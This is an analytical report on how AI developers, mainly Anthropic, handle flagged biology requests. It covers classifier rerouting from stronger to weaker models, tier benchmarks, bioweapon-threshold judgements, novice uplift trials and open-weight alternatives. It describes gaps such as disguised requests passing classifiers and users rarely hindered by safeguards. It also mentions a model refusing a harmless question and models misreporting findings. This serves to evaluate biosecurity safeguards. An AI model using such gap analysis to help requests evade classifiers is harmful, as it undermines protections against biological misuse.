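The second check adds limited protection because the system sends Opus only the requests that a classifier has already caught. If the broad classifier misses a dangerous question, it never reaches Opus, and Fable will answer it unless stopped by the narrow classifier, which also runs on Fable, or by Fable's own training.

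A dangerous request skillfully disguised as ordinary virology may trigger the broad classifier and then pass the narrow one, which is meant to allow most dual-use research. Opus 5 may still refuse the request. If it doesn't, the main remaining protection during the conversation is that it has less biological knowledge than Fable.

### How OpenAI and Google respond

A developer can refuse a flagged request, reroute it to a weaker model, take action against the account, or withhold its strongest model from the general public. For biology, Anthropic combines rerouting with refusals and restricted access to Mythos.

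OpenAI's most detailed public account of its biology safeguards, from June 2025, focuses more on the user, with the reviews and suspensions described above. It doesn't mention passing blocked requests to a weaker model. The account predates OpenAI's current models, so the company may have changed its procedure since.

The difference makes sense given what each company's classifiers flag. Fable's classifier is broad, so if Anthropic investigated every block, it would mostly investigate scientists and students. A system that looks for signs of actual misuse should flag fewer innocent people, so an account review is a more reasonable next step.

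Anthropic takes some account of who is asking. It says it is refining its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 partly by using "account trust signals", though it doesn't explain what these are. If the signals work well, two people could ask the same question and get different treatment. This could help an established laboratory, but a criminal might try to take over or imitate a trusted account.

In June 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. This resembles Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos, but the report concerned cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how OpenAI treats a biologist whose question triggers a safeguard.

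Even less information is available about Google. There appears to be no public description as detailed as Anthropic's help pages of what happens when someone sends a suspicious biology request to a Gemini model, so it is unclear whether that person would get a refusal, an answer from a weaker model or a review of their account. Outsiders therefore cannot properly compare how much help the same flagged request would get from each company.

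## How much weaker in biology are the lower-tier models?

Opus 5 now answers requests blocked on Fable 5, which is built on Mythos 5. On short biology tests, Opus 5 does about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as less dangerous mainly because it considers the model less capable of long research projects. Few published results compare the tiers on such projects.

Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic's own system cards. The biology results are for Mythos rather than Fable, because Fable's classifiers would send many of the questions to Opus, and Opus's answers would count toward Fable's score.

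### Short tests of biological skill

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its fallback was Opus 4.8, which was weaker than Mythos 5 across a range of life-science tests. Anthropic's system card for the launch reported that Mythos 5 scored 87.2 per cent at working out what a biological molecule does from its structure, against 79.0 per cent for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 66.7 per cent at finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory protocols, and Opus 4.8 scored 59.6 per cent. Among the tests with a stated score for both models, the gap ranged from about 1 point, on analysing gene activity in single cells, to 11 points, on questions about patents.

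A virology test with questions about images showed a similar gap. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, while human experts averaged 0.22, so even the weaker model scored more than twice as high as the experts. On one of two longer virology tasks, the even older Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 by 0.82 to 0.77. Anthropic attributed this to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earned marks, rather than to a drop in ability.

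Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback that summer and closed most of the gap. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compared all three newer models on an updated set of tests. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data puzzles that human experts solved | 91.4 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| Data puzzles that human experts did not solve | 51.8 | 44.7 | 44.1 |
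| Gene activity mapped across a tissue | 72.5 | 69.2 | 77.6 |
| Gene activity in single cells | 60.6 | 59.3 | 61.9 |
| Predicting how mutations affect proteins | 47.7 | 45.8 | 49.3 |
| Designing new protein sequences | 42.4 | 40.4 | 46.0 |
| Ranking protein designs for testing | 48.0 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Organic chemistry | 65.7 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 61.1 | 66.6 | 70.2 |
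| Extending a published protocol | 80.0 | 69.7 | 77.2 |

Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on eight of the ten tests. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on seven, usually by only a few points. The simple average of the ten scores is 62.1 for Opus 5, 59.8 for Mythos 5 and 63.5 for Mythos 5.1, but this is only a rough guide because the tests measure different things. So by August 2026, Fable 5 was passing blocked questions to a model, Opus 5, that did slightly better on these tests than Fable's own underlying model.

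Differences this small deserve little weight. Mythos 5 scored 83.9 per cent on the first kind of puzzle in June and 90.1 per cent in September, under a changed set-up. That shift is bigger than eight of the ten gaps between Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The ranking on the virology test also changes with the version used. Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated version, while Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the older one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

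The two protocol tests come closest to the practical help someone in a laboratory needs. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 9 points at fixing errors, but Opus 5 was the best of all the models at extending a published protocol.

### Designing RNA and predicting viral shells

Two automated tests relate more directly to CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic runs both with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Both use unpublished data, so a model can't have memorised the answers during training.

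In the RNA test, a model receives RNA sequences, each with a measured score for an unnamed property. It has to predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours to complete it. Each model got eight attempts, each with two hours of computer time and a million tokens.

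Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's average result was better than those of three-quarters of the human participants at design and 90 per cent at prediction. In one attempt, it designed a better sequence than any participant had. It was also better than Opus 4.8 at predicting which sequences would score highest.

Opus 5 removed most of that lead too. By September, Anthropic described Opus 5, not Mythos 5, as the previous best model on this task. Mythos 5.1 predicted about as well as Opus 5, and its typical designs were better.

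A longer version of the test weakly supports the idea that Mythos models do better on extended work. Each model received eight scored reports of earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos tier, and had 24 hours of computer time to improve on them. Mythos 5 did best at predicting the top sequences. But Mythos 5.1 did only about as well as Opus 5, so the advantage did not hold for the whole tier.

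The other test concerns a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 modified versions of the virus's protein shell, and the models estimated how likely each was to assemble properly. The score measures how well a model ranks working shells above failed ones. In some rounds, the models also received public data about a related virus, which could mislead them if they relied on it too heavily.

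In June, this test separated the tiers clearly. Mythos 5 had the highest typical score in every round, and the misleading data barely affected it. Given that data, Opus 4.8 did worse than a simple standard tool, and worse than it had done by reasoning alone. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that Mythos 5 had better scientific judgement, and counted it among the strongest evidence that the model might be close to CB-2.

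Three months later, Opus 5 no longer had this weakness. It scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 in the rounds with the misleading data, and Anthropic said both models reasoned effectively. One of the main signs that Mythos 5 was near the threshold therefore also applies to the fallback model.

### Long research projects

Predicting a score or fixing a protocol is a small part of developing a weapon. A team would also have to choose an approach, notice when it was failing and keep many steps consistent. Anthropic tests a model's help with these tasks in exercises where people use it for hours or days.

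In a June exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to produce a complete research plan. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to write without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic called the teams' results the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single evaluation, because the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

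With only six teams, luck could explain the order. If every ranking were equally likely, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The time saved is also an estimate, since no team wrote the plans without AI. Because every team used Mythos 5, the exercise doesn't show whether teams with Opus 4.8 would have done worse.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the model largely makes up for generalists' lack of expertise. Anthropic agreed, but added that specialists keep a modest edge because they notice technical problems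 that the model misses.

Together, the two rounds suggest that the gap between specialists and generalists is small when both have a Mythos model, but they don't show how much of this help depends on the model's tier.

The exercise changed again for Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' system cards on his blog thezvi, quotes results from two new scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Each had 16 participants. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5.

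This is the clearest comparison of the two tiers on long research. By the graders' estimate, the Mythos teams did nearly twice as much work in the same 16 hours. However, Fable's blocked requests go to Opus 5, not Opus 5.5. If Opus 5 is weaker than Opus 5.5 at long projects, as Anthropic's safeguards imply, the gap between Fable 5.2 and its fallback is wider than these figures suggest. The 15 days also can't be compared with the 72.5 from June, because the tasks were different.

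Other human trials compared the Mythos models with the internet, with earlier Mythos models or with nothing. In one trial of Mythos 5, five teams of three worked on scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic did not report a matching trial with Opus 4.8.

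In a separate trial on new chemical agents, seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and a control group of three had only the internet. The chemists with the model had a significant advantage over the others, but they still faced practical obstacles that the model could not solve. Because the trial compared Mythos with the internet, it does not measure the difference between Mythos and Opus.

The lack of comparisons is partly due to how Anthropic chooses which tests to run. Anthropic said in its September card that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Both fallback models fit that description. Anthropic judged in May that Opus 4.8 did not extend its capability frontier, and in July that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

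This policy makes sense if the goal is to decide whether each new model is the most dangerous so far. But judging fallback requires knowing how much less a particular Opus model can do than the Fable model it replaces. Measuring that would take a trial in which similar teams do the same long task, some with Opus 5 and some with Mythos.

### Why Mythos 5 fell below CB-2, but only just

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but thought it could probably speed up an expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. A model can therefore be considerably more dangerous than its predecessors and still remain below the threshold.

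The evidence for CB-2 included the crop exercise and the viral-shell test. Experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities also called it the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it did work they would otherwise have given to a specialist consultant.

On the other side, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses in Mythos 5, limited originality and poor strategic judgement. The model was good at combining and extending published research but rarely produced anything the reviewers considered new. All five teams in the catastrophic-attack trial settled on the same broad class of agent. The model tended to accept whatever approach the user proposed, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued anyway. It presented optimistic plans that reviewers repeatedly forced it to withdraw, and it underestimated how small errors add up over a long programme.

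Both weaknesses matter for a new weapon, because nobody has published a method to follow and a team can't easily check whether it is on the right track. A leading specialist is valuable for knowing which ideas are worth months of work, and a model doesn't replace the specialist if the team has to supply that judgement itself.

Anthropic also argued that AI models usually do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of them takes both scientific and AI expertise. The second point offers limited reassurance, because a team as well funded as the one CB-2 describes could presumably hire someone who knows how to use a language model. Anthropic paired every biologist in its own exercise with such a person.

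Anthropic assessed the model's biological designs on paper and did not check in a laboratory whether they would work. They might fail for reasons the graders missed, or work better than the graders expected.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did modestly better than the earlier model on automated tests, but biology experts who had probed both models for dangerous abilities rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Their median uplift score was 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

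Technically trained fellows at Anthropic also used Mythos 5.1 to try to design a new or enhanced biological agent. The model contributed substantially to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found that they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

The card also listed two weaknesses that counted against CB-2. Mythos 5.1 sometimes misreported what a scientific paper had found, and it produced laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff. The misreporting partly reflects an improvement, because Mythos 5 had sometimes invented citations and Mythos 5.1 almost never did. A weakness that helps keep one model below the threshold may be gone in the next, so each model has to be assessed afresh.

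The experts did most of this testing on a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual training to refuse. Anthropic suspected that this version was somewhat worse at scientific reasoning than the released model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. If that suspicion is right, the released model could be more capable than the experts' ratings suggest.

### Why Opus 5.5 got the broad classifier and Opus 5 did not

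In the September card, Anthropic counted Opus 5 among the weaker models that do not have the broad classifier, even though it did better than Mythos 5 on most of the short tests. Only Fable 5 received the classifier. Benchmark scores alone don't explain this decision, which makes more sense if Anthropic regards long research projects, where it considers Fable 5 stronger, as the main source of extra danger.

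Anthropic restricted Opus 5.5 because it had become better at biology. The figure of 8.4 working days is consistent with this, since it suggests that people with Opus 5.5 could do more than a week's research in two days. But without the same measurement for Opus 5, the figure doesn't show how large the improvement was or what level of ability Anthropic set as the threshold for restrictions.

Where the line falls matters because Opus 5 answers the dual-use questions redirected from the models above it. If Opus 5 is nearly as good at long research as those models, the broad classifier withholds less help than it appears to.

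The gap may have widened since then, because the top model has improved while the fallback is still Opus 5. Mowshowitz estimates from Anthropic's index of overall capability that Mythos 5.2 is almost twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. The index covers all subjects, so the gain in biology could be larger or smaller.

### How far to trust the judgements

The CB-2 decisions depend heavily on the opinions of a few people. For example, of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it an uplift score of 0. Replacing one or two people on a panel this small could change the overall assessment.

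The November exercise partly answered this criticism by using more participants than before, 16 in each scenario. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 people in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team with specialist knowledge wrote the highest-rated one. The model was still poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered. These results support the decision to keep Mythos 5.2 below CB-2.

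Anthropic may also have given the models too little computing power to show their full ability. On the RNA test, a million tokens from Fable 5.1 cost about $50, much less than two or three hours of a specialist's time. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in the longer version of the test, which allowed twice the tokens and far more time. The earlier reports it received may explain some of that gain, so the effect of extra computing power alone is unclear.

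If a Mythos model makes better use of a large budget than an Opus model does, tests with small budgets will also understate the gap between them. Publishing scores at several budgets would show whether the gap grows as the budget increases.

Another objection is that outsiders may not have checked Anthropic's conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, but the September card discloses no equivalent outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk. Outsiders including Dyno, Frontier Design Group and the independent graders took part in the testing, but the card doesn't report that any of them examined all the evidence, including the unpublished parts, and decided whether it supports the conclusion.

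A detailed account of a promising attack plan could help an attacker, which is a good reason not to publish everything. An outside assessor could still read the confidential material and publish only a verdict. That would be especially useful here because much of the evidence is expert opinion that readers can't check.

None of these objections shows that a Mythos model has crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not, and thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to be enough. He objects that Anthropic does not state what result would have changed its conclusion. He describes its risk assessments as "a function of vibes", saying the company collects a lot of data and then decides how it feels about them.

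Anthropic sets numerical marks for its automated tests. In the RNA task, for example, the lower mark is the score that beats three-quarters of the human participants, and the upper mark is the best participant's score. Anthropic considers passing a mark notable, but treats these tests as early indicators that can't establish CB-2 by themselves. Mythos 5 passed the lower mark for both design and prediction but stayed below the CB-2 threshold.

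A single trigger score could also be reached too early or too late if the test is poor. Anthropic has good reason to think that tests overstate what a model can do in practice, and it plans to drop one virology test because it increasingly doubts that a high score means a design would work. Instead of relying on one score, Anthropic could commit in advance to a combination of results, such as generalists matching specialists in a large enough exercise and producing plans that graders consider feasible.

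Without such a commitment, each new model only has to look a little better than the last, and small steps could add up to a large one. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the current method would catch a sudden jump in advance, for instance if someone found a way around the models' usual failures. Using the broad classifier as a precaution limits the harm from such a mistake for Fable and Opus 5.5, but not for Opus 5, whose lighter safeguards depend on Anthropic being right that the model is weaker in the areas that matter.

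## How much could a weaker model still help someone who means harm?

The tier comparisons show roughly how far Opus 5 trails the Mythos models, but not how much Opus 5 could help someone by itself. The best public evidence on that comes from two trials from February 2026. One found no clear benefit from AI models for novices working in a laboratory, while the other found a large benefit for novices working at a computer. Both used models from 2025, about a year older than Opus 5, so they may well understate what the current fallback model can do.

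### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In summer 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to teach themselves molecular biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For most of the trial, the strongest Claude model available was Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifier blocks can't explain the results.

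The participants had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence and represent the essential steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones.

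Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The trial found no sign of uplift, but it had too few successes to rule out a moderate amount. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

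Results on the separate tasks slightly favour the group with models. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

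Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 28 would succeed with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52. The interval includes no effect and even a lower success rate with AI, though the estimated probability that AI helps was about 85 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

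Biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected models to help more. In a companion survey, they predicted that 27 per cent of novices with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12 per cent of those without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that these forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 is well below five, but it applies only to novices with 2025 models.

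### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that are solved entirely on a computer. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one long task each, with or without models, and the longest tasks had a 13-hour limit.

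Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but labels the interval as an odds ratio interval. Going by the two percentages, accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models, which is still a far larger increase than any in the laboratory trial.

On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices with models scored 41 per cent, novices without them scored 10 per cent, and experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 31 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Ten people answered most of these questions, so the results depend heavily on how typical those ten were.

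The models didn't help on one long virology task, where novices scored 53 per cent with them and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this spared novices the hardest part, finding it. If so, much of the help a model gives novices may come from finding and explaining published research. This task was missing part of its instructions and some models refused to answer, so the result is less reliable than the others.

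AI models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On a test of general molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent on its own, while novices using models scored 25 per cent. The novices were evidently not getting all the help the models could give, and a more practised user could probably have got more.

Zhang and colleagues were most struck that 89.6 per cent of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This is a reason for concern about the protections of mid-2025, but some of those participants may never have been blocked, because many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, which most companies' safeguards allowed at the time. Fable's broad classifier would block many more of those questions and pass them to Opus 5.

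### Why the two trials disagree

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two trials and concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, whereas the main laboratory result required participants to complete three difficult tasks in a row. A person with a 40 per cent chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all three only about 6 per cent of the time.

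The usual explanation for the rest of the gap is tacit knowledge. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone skilled and failing many times. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the hand. A chatbot can describe all of this, but the person still has to do it, and students may try more than 50 times before it works.

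Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, think the barrier is less reliable than it looks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing task gives them some support, because Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard due to its reliance on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Far fewer managed the whole core sequence, so the barrier seems to vary a lot from one technique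 to another.

The models' mistakes may matter as much as the novices' manual skill. Joe Torres, a senior author of the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. In it, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate.

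The most important disagreement for judging Opus 5 is over why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot would change little, but if the main problem was wrong advice, a repeat of the trial with Opus 5 could turn out quite differently. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding makes the second explanation more plausible than it was, but they reanalysed old conversations and did not test the new models with new novices.

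Newer models still struggle with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, hid what the scientists did next and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. These results come from a start-up's own small benchmark, but they suggest that a person who can't supply such a hint will get noticeably less help from the same model than someone who can.

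Messy data is another difficulty. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Everyday laboratory work also produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Automation could eventually reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a real laboratory test in which an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote and ran a program for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. A malicious user would need access to such a robot, so people who already work in well-equipped laboratories are a bigger concern.

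No bench trial with 2026 models appears to have been published as of November 2026, so nobody has yet measured how much a model like Opus 5 helps a novice at the bench. The AI company Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

Neither published trial included the kind of trained team that CB-2 describes. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from AI than novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. So even if AI gives beginners little help, it may still help such a team.

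### What it means when a model beats virologists

Much of the concern about novices began with the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with academic partners. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model must identify the likely problem. In the format researchers generally use, the model must select all the true statements, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about once in 32 tries.

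Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent in the same study, and METR (2026) notes that it beat 94 per cent of the experts. The Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of leading virologists.

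Opus 5 scored in the same range on the virology test in Anthropic's system cards, which is very probably the same test. On this evidence, the fallback model is much better than an individual expert at troubleshooting questions, as were weaker models a year earlier.

Novices who use a model get only part of that ability. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models scored 28 per cent on the virology test, while those without scored 5 per cent. The novices with models did slightly better than the average virologist, but much worse than the best models would have done alone.

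Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argued that low test scores are more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to help much with a weapon, but one that answers them well might help a lot or hardly at all, because written questions leave out manual skill, equipment and the trial and error of real experiments.

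Ho and Berg considered the virology test more informative than most others because it targets tacit knowledge. Many other tests were no longer useful because models already scored near the maximum. They also criticised how little companies disclosed. For example, Anthropic set one danger threshold for its planning trial at five times the internet group's score of 25 per cent. That would be 125 per cent, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

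Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution. The same reasoning applies to Opus 5, which scores higher and has lighter biology safeguards than the Fable models. They had called for physical trials to settle the matter, but warned that these could also mislead. Supplying a ready-made laboratory may overstate uplift, and ending after a few weeks may understate it; Hong and colleagues' trial did both.

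SecureBio combines several biosecurity tests into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index, to track models across generations. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores have clearly risen over time. Some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because they refuse more of the risky questions, and the index can count refusals against them. A newer model can therefore know more than its predecessor and still score lower because it has better safeguards.

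The index has the weakness that Ho and Berg identified, because it combines only results from computer tests. It is good evidence that the knowledge available from any tier increases with each release, but how much of that increase would carry over to laboratory work is still unknown.

### Where a blocked user could go instead

A person whose request Fable blocks could use a rival company's chatbot or an open-weight model as well as Opus 5. Participants in both trials had models from several companies, and about half of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study expressed uncertainty when the models gave different answers. Comparing answers is a crude way for a novice to notice a mistake, but it doesn't depend on any single company's best model.

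Rival services offer models of similar strength, as the tie between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on LabBench suggests. They also have their own safeguards, which at OpenAI include account reviews, but the companies' rules may not all cover the same things. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological risk evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though some of these companies may have published them since.

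The other option is an open-weight model. For the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a computational biologist asked several models a harmless question about how a technique for preparing patient samples works, and a molecular biologist graded their reports. Opus 5.5 refused. Opus 5 scored 75 per cent, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85 per cent at their highest settings. DeepSeek's report cost five cents. One question and one judge are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that a blocked user may find an alternative about as good as the fallback.

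*BioTIER* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis in which Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Opus 5 came out in July, so on that estimate open models would have reached the general level of July's best closed models by November.

The four-month figure may not hold for biology. It comes from Epoch's index of general capability, in which strong results in programming or mathematics can offset weak ones elsewhere. Small specialised models may close the gap faster. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says that in biology, unlike in general AI, a fairly light model with the right genetic data can do advanced design work without enormous computing power. Someone would still have to make and test what it designed. Open models could instead be further behind on long research projects, where Anthropic sees the main difference between its own tiers.

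The most detailed biological tests of open-weight models come from Reflection, which compared its own model, Beam, with 12 others in November 2026. The table shows some results from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Scores are percentages, and the expert scores are approximate reference points.

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
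| Advanced biology problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen questions. The best virology score is close to Opus 5's, though Reflection left out the questions with images, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Beam ranked eighth on general molecular biology but first, by a fraction of a point, on pathogens. A single figure for how far open models lag would hide differences like this.

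The models also differed in how often they refused. Reflection gave them 398 high-risk requests that a model should decline under SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark. Beam declined 64.6 per cent and two others declined 61.3 and 77.1 per cent, but none of the remaining ten declined more than 36 per cent. The benchmark counts any substantive reply as an answer, even a wrong or incomplete one, so these figures don't measure how useful the answers were.

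Reflection then ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education beyond school. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a known pandemic virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3 and nothing else. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

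Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this because it had no comparison group with only the internet. It does suggest that most complete beginners can't turn five hours with a strong open model into a workable plan. But as the one high score suggests, average scores may not reflect what a rare person who is unusually good at using the model could do, and that person matters most to a developer worried about catastrophe.

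Reflection judged Beam's additional biological risk to be immaterial because comparable open models already exist. Meta used similar reasoning for an open model that writes code. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model did no better in biology than other open models, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but if every developer compares its model with the latest ones already available, overall risk can rise a little with each release without any developer having to call the increase material.

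## Does answering from a weaker model reduce the risk?

Answering from a weaker model reduces the risk only if that model is much less useful for making a weapon, and if the person can't get the stronger model's help some other way. Anthropic made the case for Fable 5 in August 2026, and its argument has three premises:

1. Fable could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find anywhere else.
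2. Opus 5 has less biological ability than Fable, so it can't help that person as much.
3. The broad classifier generally catches dual-use and harmful requests, including those that look like ordinary research.

If all three hold, a malicious user who gets answers from Opus 5 is less likely to succeed than one who gets them from Fable. How much less likely depends on numbers nobody has measured, but a simple formula shows which matter most.

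### A formula for the risk removed

The formula counts whole projects, meaning sustained attempts to make a weapon:

risk removed = share of harmful projects held to the weaker model × (chance of success with the strong model − chance of success with the weak model)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team has a 5 per cent chance of success with Fable and a 2 per cent chance with the weaker model, Opus 5, and the classifier limits 95 per cent of such projects to Opus 5. The average chance of success then falls by 0.95 × (5 − 2), or 2.85 percentage points, from 5 per cent to 2.15 per cent. If the weaker model improves enough to give the team a 4 per cent chance, the same classifier lowers the average only to 4.05 per cent.

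The table shows the team's average chance of success for other invented values, always starting from 5 per cent with the strong model.

| Chance of success with the weak model | 50% of projects held | 95% held | 99% held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.50% | 2.15% | 2.03% |
| 3% | 4.00% | 3.10% | 3.02% |
| 4% | 4.50% | 4.05% | 4.01% |
| 5% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

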